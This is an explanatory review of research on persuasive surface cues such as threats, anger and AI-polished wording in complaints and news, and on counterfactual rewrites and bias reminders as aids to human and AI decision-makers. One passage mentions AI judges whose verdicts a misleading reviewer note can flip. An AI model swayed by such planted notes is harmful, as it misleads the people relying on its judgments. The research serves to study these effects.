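# Showing decision-makers a text with and without its persuasive cues: counterfactual explanations and bias reminders in AI-assisted judgment

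## Surface cues, substance and the two interventions

People who decide complaints, insurance claims, job applications and court cases work largely from text, and features of the text that have little to do with the merits can sway them. For example, a threat to sue may make a complaint more likely to succeed, and polished prose may win an applicant an interview. AI assistants now read many of the same texts and advise on the decisions, and researchers have tested two ways an assistant might correct such errors. It can show the decision-maker what the text, or the AI's own verdict, would look like without the feature, or it can remind the decision-maker that a particular bias may be at work. Experiments on these interventions measure how strongly the feature still influences decisions and how often the decisions are right, two outcomes that are easy to confuse.

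Take an invented complaint to a bank:

> On 3 March you charged me a $35 overdraft fee. I had paid in $400 at your branch at 2:10 that afternoon, and under your terms a deposit before 5 p.m. counts on the same day. I enclose the stamped slip. Please refund the fee.

Another version keeps every word and adds two sentences at the end:

> If I have not heard from you in ten days, I will sue. I also demand $500 for the trouble you have caused me.

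Whether the bank should refund the fee depends on the time of the deposit and the terms of the account. These are part of the complaint's substance, meaning the facts and reasons in it that bear on the decision. The threat and the demand change neither the time nor the terms. If they make a reviewer more likely to uphold the complaint, they are surface cues, meaning features that sway the reader but carry little or no evidence relevant to the decision.

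Surface cues and substance are harder to separate in real complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which deals with complaints to banks, the rater has to judge only the writing, not the merits of the complaint. Yet the rating sheet includes the severity of the financial harm and how clearly the customer alleges a specific bank error, which both matter to the merits. Conversely, a measure that appears to capture substance may capture only surface cues. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts persuasive language into 15 dimensions, including politeness, urgency, authority and evidence. Its evidence score picks up statistics, named sources and web links, so a complaint full of wrong figures would score well. Gong, Wang and colleagues warn that the score does not establish whether a claim is true.

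### Why readers fall back on cues

The standard account comes from research on persuasion around 1980. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which a reader works through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which the reader applies a quick rule of thumb, such as trusting experts. The rule saves effort, but readers who use it will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently on a closer look. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, made much the same distinction between a central route, in which the reader weighs the merits of the case, and a peripheral route, in which the reader relies on simple cues.

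Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as a switch to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss that topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of how likable the administrator was. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments.

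The number of arguments in this design could itself have worked as a cue, since six arguments look more impressive than two even to someone who weighs none of them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, kept the number at eight and varied the quality. Their 145 students heard a case for compulsory final-year exams, attributed to either a national commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students were influenced mainly by the quality of the arguments if the exams might arrive the following year, but mainly by the source if they were ten years off. A reviewer with a long queue of complaints and no personal stake in any of them seems more like the students in the ten-year group. Chaiken, in *Heuristic Model of Persuasion*, also counts surface features of the message itself among the cues readers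 rely on.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, argue that people can read carefully and rely on cues at the same time. They describe an experiment in which people read about a new answering machine, either in *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or in a Kmart leaflet. People who thought their opinion would count followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, even if the source pointed the other way. When the arguments were mixed, the same description drew more favourable thoughts if it came from *Consumer Reports*. A threat in a muddled complaint may similarly affect how a reviewer interprets the complaint, even if the reviewer reads every line.

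Chaiken and Ledgerwood also explain that readers want a certain level of confidence before they settle on a judgment, and work until they reach it. If a rule of thumb gives them enough confidence, they don't go on to read closely.

How much to rely on the two-route theory is debatable. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, report that the replication project Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Using a revised procedure with 1,219 participants at nine sites, they did find the effect, but it was much smaller than before. The broad distinction between the two routes probably holds, but confident predictions about who will read carefully, and when, look less safe.

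### Counterfactuals and reminders

A counterfactual text adds or removes one cue and leaves the substance intact. A reviewer who has just read the angry complaint would see a calm version of it. The hope is that reviewers will notice when a cue has swayed them. If they would uphold the angry version but reject the calm one, only the threat and the demand can explain the difference, and they may go back to the deposit slip. The method is related to the older advice to consider the opposite. It also draws on a habit documented by psychologists. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) reviews their work and notes that people tend to think about causes when they imagine what might have been.

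Removing a persuasive cue can also remove a fact. If the $500 were the total of other payments that bounced because of the bank's mistake, deleting the demand would also delete that fact, and the reviewer would be comparing two different cases.

A model counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the AI's output, so it concerns the AI rather than the text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements to explain automated decisions without exposing how the system works. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. In general form, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else constant, it would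 have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is the smallest that would change the output, though Wachter and colleagues think that several different statements will often be more informative than one.

They meant the statement for the applicant, who could use it to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. A decision-maker can use the same statement to judge how far to trust the AI's advice. If an assistant recommends upholding the bank complaint but would have recommended rejecting it without the threat, the reviewer has good reason to set the recommendation aside. If the recommendation would have changed only if the deposit had been made at 5:30 p.m., it rests on the right fact. In principle, this guards against overreliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong.

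The counterfactual is still a statement about the AI. Wachter and colleagues stress that it describes what a system "believes", which need not match reality, and give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A different star sign would change that belief but has no bearing on honesty. So the reviewer learns what influenced the assistant, but nothing directly about the deposit or the reviewer's own leanings. People have trouble keeping this distinction in mind, as did the judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) and the lay users in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022). Even the basic benefit of counterfactuals is uncertain. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared them with other explanations and with no explanation, and did not confirm the gains in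 understanding and trust that earlier work had found for counterfactuals that name a single alternative value.

A bias reminder is a short notice that a named bias, the decision-maker's own or the AI's, may affect the judgment. For the bank complaint it might read: "Reviewers tend to uphold complaints more often when the customer threatens legal action." The reminder contains nothing about this customer, so it can help only through what the reviewer does next. On Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account, it could lower the reviewer's confidence in a first impression or raise the confidence the reviewer wants before signing off. Either would widen the gap between actual and desired confidence, which the reviewer would have to close by reading carefully. Petty and Cacioppo also list a forewarning of persuasive intent among the factors that affect how hard people scrutinise a message, and in which direction.

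A reviewer who is reminded that threats sway people still doesn't know by how much, and may overcorrect by marking down everyone who makes a threat. Motivation to judge carefully also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to check the account terms.

### Cue effect and accuracy

The cue effect is the difference in favourable decisions between texts with the cue and the same texts without it:

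**cue effect = P(uphold | cue) − P(uphold | no cue)**

P(uphold | cue) is the probability that the reviewer upholds a complaint that contains the cue. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct answer, which is determined independently of the cue. For the bank complaint, that answer would come from the deposit slip and the account terms.

Suppose half of all complaints are valid, and valid and invalid complaints contain threats equally often. When a complaint contains a threat, a reviewer upholds 80% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones, or 60% overall. Without a threat, the reviewer upholds 60% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, or 40% overall. The cue effect is 20 percentage points.

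Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Among complaints with a threat, the reviewer correctly upholds 80% of the valid ones and correctly rejects 60% of the invalid ones, an average of 70%. Among complaints without a threat, the figures are 60% and 80%, which also average 70%. A reviewer who upholds half of all complaints at random would look better if judged only by the cue effect, which would be zero, but would be only 50% accurate.

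The table adds three more invented reviewers. The middle columns give the percentage of complaints that each one upholds.

| Reviewer | Valid, threat | Invalid, threat | Valid, no threat | Invalid, no threat | Cue effect (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by threats | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 | +20 | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Ignores threats | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
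| Overcorrects | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | −20 | 70% |
| Reads better, still swayed | 90 | 30 | 70 | 10 | +20 | 80% |

An intervention that made the swayed reviewer ignore threats, as the other reviewer does, would remove the whole cue effect without improving accuracy. In this example, a threat raises the uphold rate by 20 points for valid and invalid complaints alike, so the extra correct decisions and the extra wrong ones cancel out. Accuracy here depends on the difference in uphold rates between valid and invalid complaints, while the cue effect is the difference between complaints with and without a threat. An intervention can change one difference without changing the other. Removing the cue effect might still be worthwhile, because customers with the same facts would have the same chance of success whether or not they made a threat. Evidence of this gain in consistency, however, would not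 show that decisions had become more accurate.

### When the cue is evidence

So far a threat has carried no information about merit, but it might well carry some, because people with strong cases expect to win and may be more willing to threaten. Suppose that half of all complaints are valid, and that 60% of valid complaints and 20% of invalid ones contain a threat. A complaint then has a 75% chance of being valid if it contains a threat and a 33% chance if it doesn't.

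The swayed reviewer now does better than the one who ignores threats. The swayed reviewer upholds 72% of valid complaints (80% of the six in ten that contain threats and 60% of the rest) and rejects 76% of invalid ones, for an accuracy of 74%. The reviewer who ignores threats stays at 70%, four points lower. If threats instead appeared in 20% of valid and 60% of invalid complaints, the swayed reviewer's accuracy would drop to 66%, and ignoring threats would help.

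When a cue is more common in complaints with merit, comparing old files with and without it doesn't isolate its effect on the reviewer. Because threats are more common among valid complaints, the reviewer who ignores them still upholds 60% of complaints with a threat and 43% of those without. The 17-point gap comes from differences in who makes threats, not from any bias in the reviewer. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) raises a similar concern about 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, where the people who write certain kinds of complaint may also be less able to help the agency resolve them. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing the same complaint in two versions, which keeps the merits the same.

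Some psychologists reject the division into cues and arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, treat both as evidence, which persuades anyone who holds a rule connecting it to the conclusion. A person who believes that experts are right can reason from a scientist's credentials just as logically as another person reasons from damage to the ozone layer. On this view, a reviewer who believes that only people with good cases threaten to sue need not be lazy. If the belief is false, reading the complaint more slowly will not correct it, but figures on how often people who threaten to sue have good cases might.

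Madsen and Wong (2023) tested the two views against each other in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*. Their 260 participants read about a woman weighing a man's advice on a purchase or a bet, and judged how likely she was to follow it. Making the adviser reliable rather than unreliable moved the answers by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and making his arguments strong rather than weak moved them by 0.13. Both had an effect whether or not the woman was knowledgeable and had much at stake. This fits the Bayesian model, in which the source counts as evidence, better than the two-route model. But the two-route model is about the reader's own involvement, and the study varied only the involvement of the woman the participants were imagining.

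The question, then, is how much weight a cue deserves. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models bias in AI-assisted decisions by raising each ratio to a power, where 1 is correct use and anything above 1 is too much weight. The same method works for the threat. If 60% of valid complaints and 20% of invalid ones contain a threat, the ratio is 3, and even prior odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the complaint is valid. A reviewer who squares the ratio gets 9 to 1, or 90%. A good intervention would bring the power back to 1, not down to 0, which would discard the evidence. If threats are equally common in valid and invalid complaints, the ratio is 1 and no power changes it, so a reviewer who is still swayed by a threat must have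 the ratio itself wrong.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found a version of this trade-off with AI judges, which are language models that score texts or decide between them. Simple protections against a misleading note from a reviewer prevented some harmful changes of verdict but also blocked some helpful corrections.

Real cues can mislead in either direction, and their value as evidence can change over time. In 2024/25 the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, upheld about 27% of complaints from professional representatives and about 37% of those from consumers acting for themselves. If its decisions are taken as correct, a representative's letterhead was on average a sign of a weaker case. In 2025/26 the service charged representatives for cases beyond a free allowance of ten. The service's *Charging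 professional representatives one year on* puts their uphold rate at 37% over the first three quarters of that year, up from 25% the previous year. The fee may have deterred weak cases, but the figures alone cannot establish that.

Easy access to AI writing can also change how much people rely on a cue. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a freelance job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely, and the correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers relied on work histories instead. Better wording seems to win more relief for consumers who file complaints, but this effect could also weaken, since *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites evidence that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT.

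## Financial complaints: the same facts in better wording

Consumers in the United States can complain about a bank, lender or credit bureau through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The firm must respond, and it closes the case with money, another remedy such as a correction or a modified loan, or only an explanation. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) used 1,134,512 of these complaints, filed between March 2015 and March 2024, to find out whether people who write with AI get more relief. They counted both money and other remedies as relief. Relief is not a ruling on the merits, because the firm is a party to the dispute and may pay a customer with a weak case just to close the file.

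### Detecting AI-written complaints

The CFPB's records don't show who used AI, so Shin and colleagues ran every complaint through a commercial detector, which estimates the probability that AI wrote a text. An earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2025), identifies the detector as Winston AI. Most scores were near 0% or 100%. They treated a complaint as AI-written if it scored at least 99% and as human-written if it scored at most 5%, and left the rest out of the comparison. A second detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of texts.

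The dates provide a better check on the detector. Hardly any complaints reached 99% before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the detector rarely mistook human prose for AI prose. By March 2024 the share was 9.8%. The check can't show how often the detector mistook AI prose for human prose. People who used ChatGPT lightly, or rewrote its draft in their own words, may have ended up in the human group.

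Among complaints filed after the release, firms granted relief on 49.3% of the AI-written ones and 39.9% of the human-written ones, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. The difference shrinks to roughly 5 points after controlling for the month and about 200 types of issue, so part of it reflects what people complained about and when.

### The instrumental variable

People who use ChatGPT may differ from other consumers in ways the database doesn't record. They might be more persistent, or have weaker cases. One way around this problem is to use an instrumental variable, which makes people more or less likely to use AI but has no other connection to the outcome. If relief is more common where this variable makes AI use more common, AI use must be the reason.

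Shin and colleagues used two instruments, both measured by zip code in 2017–2021, before ChatGPT existed. One was the share of households with internet access. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, on the reasoning that these residents have more to gain from help with writing. Both predicted AI use. The method also assumes that internet access and home language affect relief only through AI use (the exclusion restriction).

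Shin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that complaint handlers are unlikely to look up such statistics about a customer's neighbourhood. They also control for local income, education and employment. Finally, they found no significant relationship between either instrument and relief in 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The estimate takes two steps. The first predicts how likely each complaint is to be AI-written. The second predicts relief from AI use and from the part of AI use that the first step failed to predict. Including that part is meant to account for hidden differences between users and non-users. The second step also controls for the meaning of each complaint, which a language model has summarised in 384 numbers. AI use raises the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9). A separate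 before-and-after comparison of areas that took up AI with areas that never did gave an estimate of 5.7 points.

One reason to treat the 6.9 with some caution is that the link between neighbourhood and outcome can change over time. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that complaints from low-income and African American zip codes were 30% less likely to end in financial restitution. This gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew substantially under Trump. A test on complaints from before ChatGPT can't rule out another shift after 2022, and the controls don't include race.

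The other reason is that the interval looks too narrow for the instruments, which predict AI use reliably but very weakly. On a rough calculation from the published figures, they account for about 0.01% of the variation in AI use. A standard linear estimate that relied only on this share would have a margin of error of tens of percentage points, so most of the precision must come from comparing individual complaints and from the assumed form of the model. The 6.9 is therefore more like a carefully adjusted comparison than the result of a natural experiment.

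### Three experiments

Even a perfect estimate from the field data would not show how AI changed the complaints. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help may learn which law applies, or may file a complaint they would otherwise never have written. Shin and colleagues therefore ran three online experiments, with 1,010 participants in total, to isolate the effect of the wording.

For the first two, they took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT produce three versions of each, edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism, with the factual content unchanged. They chose these qualities because participants in a pilot study had most wanted help with them. Participants imagined that they handled complaints, read five, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. Nobody saw two versions of the same complaint.

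| Experiment | Who judged | What ChatGPT edited | Effect of editing on the rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 20 complaints, for clarity, coherence or professionalism | +0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same 20 complaints | +0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 complaints, for clarity only, with length matched | +0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

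These effects can be compared with the results of another pilot study, in which 216 people rated 108 complaints from before 2022. Complaints on which firms had paid scored only 0.53 points higher than those on which they hadn't. Editing raised scores by more than half of this gap in the first two experiments and by about a third of it in the last.

Length may explain some of the effect. The edited complaints matched the originals in length only in the third experiment, where clarity edits added 0.17 points, compared with 0.26 in the first. The intervals overlap and the two experiments used different complaints, so the drop could also be due to chance.

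ChatGPT's edits may also have changed some of the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, AI models restyled CFPB complaints under an instruction to preserve every fact. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%. If ChatGPT changed facts as often in the experiments, a few of the edited complaints would have had a stronger case in addition to better wording.

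### Surface cue or clearer facts?

Shin and colleagues call their result a presentation effect and classify clarity, fluency and professionalism as peripheral cues, in the sense of Petty and Cacioppo's theory. This seems right for professionalism, since a businesslike tone is little evidence of whether a bank charged a fee wrongly. Clarity is harder to classify, because a reviewer who can't work out when the customer made a deposit can't give the date any weight. Putting the events in order adds no facts, but it lets the reviewer use those already in the complaint.

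Both readings fit a gain of about 7 points. Suppose half of all complaints are valid, and firms grant relief on 60% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. If polish works purely as a cue, it might raise these rates to 67% and 27%, so the overall relief rate rises by 7 points and accuracy stays at 70%. If polish instead makes the facts easier to see, it might raise relief on valid complaints to 74% and leave invalid ones at 20%. The overall relief rate rises by the same 7 points, but accuracy rises to 77%.

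To tell these apart, an experimenter would need complaints with known merits, and would check whether editing widens the gap between good and bad ones. Shin and colleagues' main results average over good and bad complaints. Their control for meaning doesn't answer the question either, because two complaints can mean the same thing while one is much harder to follow. Comparing kinds of edit doesn't answer it either. Edits for professionalism had the largest effect in the first experiment, at 0.38 points, but in a pilot study with 490 people every kind of edit improved all three qualities, so complaints edited for professionalism also became clearer.

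Some indirect evidence comes from AI systems that decide complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* had three such systems choose remedies for complaints written in 36 styles, which imitated writers of different ages, regions, education and social status. The rate of monetary remedies differed by at most half a percentage point between groups of writers. Changes to the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much influence as style. This is roughly what we would expect if clumsy prose affects human readers mainly by obscuring the facts, since language models presumably have little trouble finding the facts in it. But tone may affect the models less than it affects people, and rewriting a complaint to imitate a social group is different from polishing it. Human readers most likely respond to both clarity and tone, but nobody has measured how much each matters.

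### AI as an equalizer

Shin and colleagues think AI can narrow the gap between consumers who write well and those who don't. Early adoption was faster in zip codes where more people speak a language other than English at home. Their model also indicates that, without AI, the people who used it would have got less relief than otherwise similar people who didn't. They propose building AI writing help into the CFPB's complaint form and checking whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike. They warn that if firms discount AI-written complaints, they would mostly hurt people already at a disadvantage.

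The argument is strong whichever answer to the previous question is right. If clear writing conveys the facts, AI helps people with valid complaints to be understood. If polish is only a cue, educated consumers already benefit from it, and giving everyone that benefit is fairer than leaving it to a few, even if decisions become no more accurate.

The evidence doesn't fully support this argument. Adopters' lower initial chance of success doesn't show that AI helps them more than it would help others, although Shin and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. The estimate of that lower chance comes from the same model as the 6.9 points and shares its weaknesses. AI use was also higher where more households had internet access, so the people with the least access were missing out.

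### Emotional wording can backfire

Rhetorical changes don't always help the writer. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that emotional wording made false claims less convincing, the opposite of what they had expected. They wrote calm and emotional versions of claims that fact-checkers had debunked. In two experiments with about 1,000 participants each, readers who saw no fact-check believed the emotional versions less, by 0.33 and 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

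A third analysis covered 509 people who rated both true and false headlines on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so readers got better at telling them apart. On these figures, emotional wording makes belief more accurate on average only if fewer than about 71% of headlines are true. Phillips and colleagues note that most people see more true news than false, in which case the effect could make them less accurate.

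The effect also varied widely between claims. Across all three experiments, emotional wording lowered believability by an average of 0.22 points, with a standard deviation between claims of about 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would make roughly one claim in five more believable.

Google has shown millions of people videos that warn against emotional manipulation, on the theory that emotion makes falsehoods persuasive. In these experiments, however, emotion made most of the claims less persuasive, so a bias reminder like this might lead readers to discount emotional messages even further, including true ones. The initial doubt may not last, though. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research in which scepticism about sensational headlines faded over time.

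Phillips and colleagues measured belief, but a complaint handler has to decide whether to pay. A handler could find an angry customer less credible and still pay to avoid trouble.

### Anger, threats and demands

Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, tested how much compensation an angrier customer gets for the same grievance. They asked 157 business students in Israel and Singapore to play a bank employee answering a complaint about a 1.3% quarterly commission. Both versions of the complaint stated that the customer was really angry and asked for compensation. The milder one included "please", while the harsher one demanded immediate payment and added exclamation marks and "How dare you!"

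In Israel the harsher customer received $259 on average and the milder one $132. In Singapore the harsher customer received $76 and the milder one $218. Glikson and colleagues attribute the reversal to power distance, or how far people accept inequalities of status. They found the same pattern within one country, among 131 MBA students in the United States. Students low in power distance gave the harsher customer $129 and the milder one $67, while those high in power distance gave them $87 and $166.

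According to a statistical analysis of their answers, the students low in power distance paid the harsher customer more because they felt threatened. The questions about threat included how likely the customer was to harm the company's reputation and to tell others about the complaint, so fear of bad publicity may partly explain this. The other students paid the harsher customer less because they found the anger inappropriate. A reminder that "angry customers get more" would therefore be accurate only for handlers low in power distance.

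In a further study, 65 people with experience of service work read a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee. They also saw a notice that customers at this firm could not harm employees and that employees did not feel threatened. Almost all the participants were low in power distance, yet they gave the harsher customer less than the milder one ($20.62 against $27.72). Glikson and colleagues attribute this to the notice. They may well be right, but every group in that study saw it, and the complaint and the sums at stake had also changed.

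The best evidence on explicit threats to sue comes from public records offices. In *Honey v. vinegar*, Cuillier (2010) randomly assigned public agencies to receive a friendly or a threatening letter. The threatening letter cited the law and ended with a subtle threat to litigate. The Student Press Law Center's *Need public records?* (2010) reports the results. Among 106 police agencies in Arizona, 4% of those sent the friendly letter produced records, compared with 14% of those sent the threatening one, a difference of about five agencies if the two letters went to equal numbers. The effect was clearer among 219 school districts, where 51% complied with a friendly letter, 50% with a neutral one and 74% with a threatening one.

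Any requester was entitled to these records, so releasing them was always the correct decision. Compared with the neutral letter, the threat therefore raised both compliance and accuracy by 24 points. But the experiment included no requests that the agencies should have refused, and a threat might have led them to release those records too. The letter's legal citations also gave the clerk substantive information about what the law required. One of Cuillier's explanations is that agencies pass threatening letters to their lawyers, who know the rules better than the clerk does. If so, the threat worked by changing who read the request. According to the abstract quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Asking nicely not getting it done?*, agencies behaved more helpfully towards friendly requesters.

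Evidence on demands for compensation is weaker. Haendler and Heimer (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, analysed nearly two million CFPB complaints filed since 2014. Successful complainants received $1,470 on average. According to the abstract, reproduced in Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), consumers with higher income and education more often ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and this makes firms more responsive. Because the same people do all of these things, the data can't show what the request alone achieves. Experiments in which judges saw a settlement demand isolate its effect better, as phishing experiments do for threats and rewards. None of the complaint studies adds only a threat to sue or a demand for money to an otherwise identical complaint. A demand can also be more than a cue, because it tells the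 firm what would settle the matter, and a customer who never asks for a refund may get only an explanation.

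## Showing the text with and without the cue

If threats to sue make reviewers more generous, an assistant could show the reviewer the same complaint with the threat taken out. No one appears to have published an experiment that gave people both an original message and a copy without its threat, demand for compensation or other persuasive cue, with or without a bias reminder, and recorded their decisions. Researchers have tested parts of the idea, though, and their results give some indication of when it would work.

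### The nearest experiments

Most of the relevant experiments showed readers a single text. Bagozzi and Mauriello (2026) had AI rewrite real news articles in neutral or extreme wording, with balanced or one-sided framing, and gave them to about 180 people in the United States. Another 45 formed a baseline group. Extreme wording worsened readers' reactions to the articles. The experiment tested the removal of a cue, but each reader saw only one version, and the outcomes (emotions, perceptions and credibility) have no correct answer. It also tested the effect of disclosing AI's involvement, but that disclosure doesn't name a bias.

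*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested AI rewrites that lower the emotional intensity of news. The rewrites made readers more receptive across party lines, but by less than the language models predicted. So an assistant's prediction is a poor guide to how people will react to its rewrite. Readers can also be receptive to a false report, which means greater receptivity doesn't show that their judgment is more accurate.

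Phillips and colleagues come closer to measuring accuracy because they used claims known to be false. Readers found the calm versions more convincing, so showing them only those versions would have made them more likely to believe the false claims.

In one study that PsyPost describes, some of the 503 participants read headlines with a sensational opener, such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain", while others read the plain headlines. After 54 days, everyone rated the headlines again without the openers. Because the gap was so long, the study tests what people remember rather than what they notice when comparing two versions.

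An experiment testing both the paired versions and the bias reminder would need complaints whose correct outcome is known, each written with and without a threat. Reviewers would decide each case after seeing the original complaint alone, with its other version, with a reminder, or with both. When the original contained no threat, the other version would have to add one. Otherwise only threatening complaints would come with a second version, and reviewers could identify them from that alone. Some reviewers should also read the original twice, because a second reading alone might improve accuracy.

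### Making the copy

Take an invented message to an online shop:

> The kettle I bought from you on 4 May started leaking on 19 May and tripped the fuse in my kitchen. Your website promises a refund for any fault within 30 days. You have ignored me twice, which is a disgrace. Refund the £45 and pay the £60 I spent on an electrician, or I will take you to court.

The assistant has to find the cue, rewrite the message without it, check that the facts are unchanged and show both versions. Software for finding cues already exists. *VIGIL* (Kang et al., 2026) presents a browser extension that detects wording likely to trigger a bias, such as loaded language or an appeal to authority, and tries to mitigate it.

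In the kettle message, such a tool might pick out the threat of court, the word "disgrace" and the demand for £60. These differ in how closely they are tied to the facts. The threat is separate from them, in the last seven words. "Disgrace" is a comment on the fact that the shop twice failed to respond. The demand is partly factual, because £60 is what the electrician cost.

The assistant can remove the threat by deleting those seven words, so that the message ends with "Refund the £45 and pay the £60 I spent on an electrician." It should leave "disgrace" in place, because if the copy lacked both, the reviewer couldn't tell which had affected their judgment.

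Anger takes more work to remove, and the result depends on the instructions given to the model. *MANTIS* (2026), which alters news articles to test fake-news detectors, tells the model to change only the emotional expression and keep the events, claims and level of certainty the same. *Can AI Debias the News?* allows at most two edits per sentence unless more are strictly necessary. The model must keep legitimate criticism and reduce only its intensity. Bad outcomes must still be recognisable as bad, so the model may write "negatively impact" but not just "impact".

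A model with no such rules, asked merely to make the kettle message calmer, might produce this:

> The kettle I bought from you in May has started leaking. Your website promises a refund for any fault within 30 days. I have written to you twice. Could you please refund the £45 and, if possible, contribute to the cost of an electrician?

From this version, the reviewer can no longer tell whether the fault appeared within 30 days, how much the electrician's bill was, or what caused it. The version also adds two claims the customer never made, that the earlier contacts were in writing and that the shop's payment for the electrician was optional. The word "please" is a new cue, which Glikson and colleagues used to soften the milder of their complaints. A hurried checker might still approve this version because it reads well.

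*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has a checklist for human validators that would catch most of these errors. Validators must reject a paraphrase that flips a negation, changes a number, changes or omits a name or date, alters the modality (such as "must" to "may"), reverses a comparison, swaps who did what to whom, or otherwise adds, omits or weakens something in a way that changes the claim.

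In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) rewrote comments to test whether software that detects toxic comments reacts to the mere mention of a group. A language model produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment, following an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". Software then removed rewrites that differed too much from the original in wording or meaning, or that still seemed to mention the group. Human raters judged whether the remaining rewrites were fluent, still referred to the group and deserved the same label as the original (toxic or not), and scored how similar they were to it in meaning from 0 to 4.

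Fryer and colleagues accepted rewrites that scored 2 or above, which would be too lenient for complaints. One of their rewrites turned "Some people are born transgender" into "Some people are born left-handed". This is useful for testing a toxicity detector, since neither sentence is toxic, but a comparable edit to a complaint would change the events it describes. A rewritten complaint needs a 4, which they give only to copies with no unnecessary changes and no new information.

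AI can do some of the checking, but it is better at catching blatant changes than subtle ones. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, the two models that audited the restyled complaints recognised 98% and 99% of the edits that deliberately strengthened or weakened a customer's case. On ordinary rewrites, they agreed 84.5% of the time about whether a material fact had changed. Because most rewrites passed, this is only slightly more than the 82% or so expected if both had flagged rewrites at random at the same rates. Comparing the figures in the two versions wouldn't be enough either, because dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of rewrites, and many of the changes the auditors flagged concerned certainty, responsibility or events.

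### How much of the cue remains

Some cues, such as the sentiment of a review, run through a whole text and are hard to remove. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) instructed two language models, GPT-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B, to make each of 2,000 Amazon reviews completely neutral while keeping all other information. In a two-step version, the model first listed the parts that revealed the sentiment and then rewrote the review without them. Three people followed the same two steps on 152 reviews.

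Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues then trained a classifier on the rewritten reviews to tell whether the original was positive or negative. About half were positive, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Another classifier predicted the type of product, as a rough test of whether the rewriting had kept other information.

| Version of the reviews | Sentiment predicted correctly | Product type predicted correctly |
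|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B, two steps | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4, one step | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| Human editors, two steps | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4, two steps | 75.7% | 94.5% |

Even after GPT-4's best attempt, the classifier kept two-thirds of its original advantage over guessing. The figures for the human editors have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but they don't suggest that people are much better at this than GPT-4.

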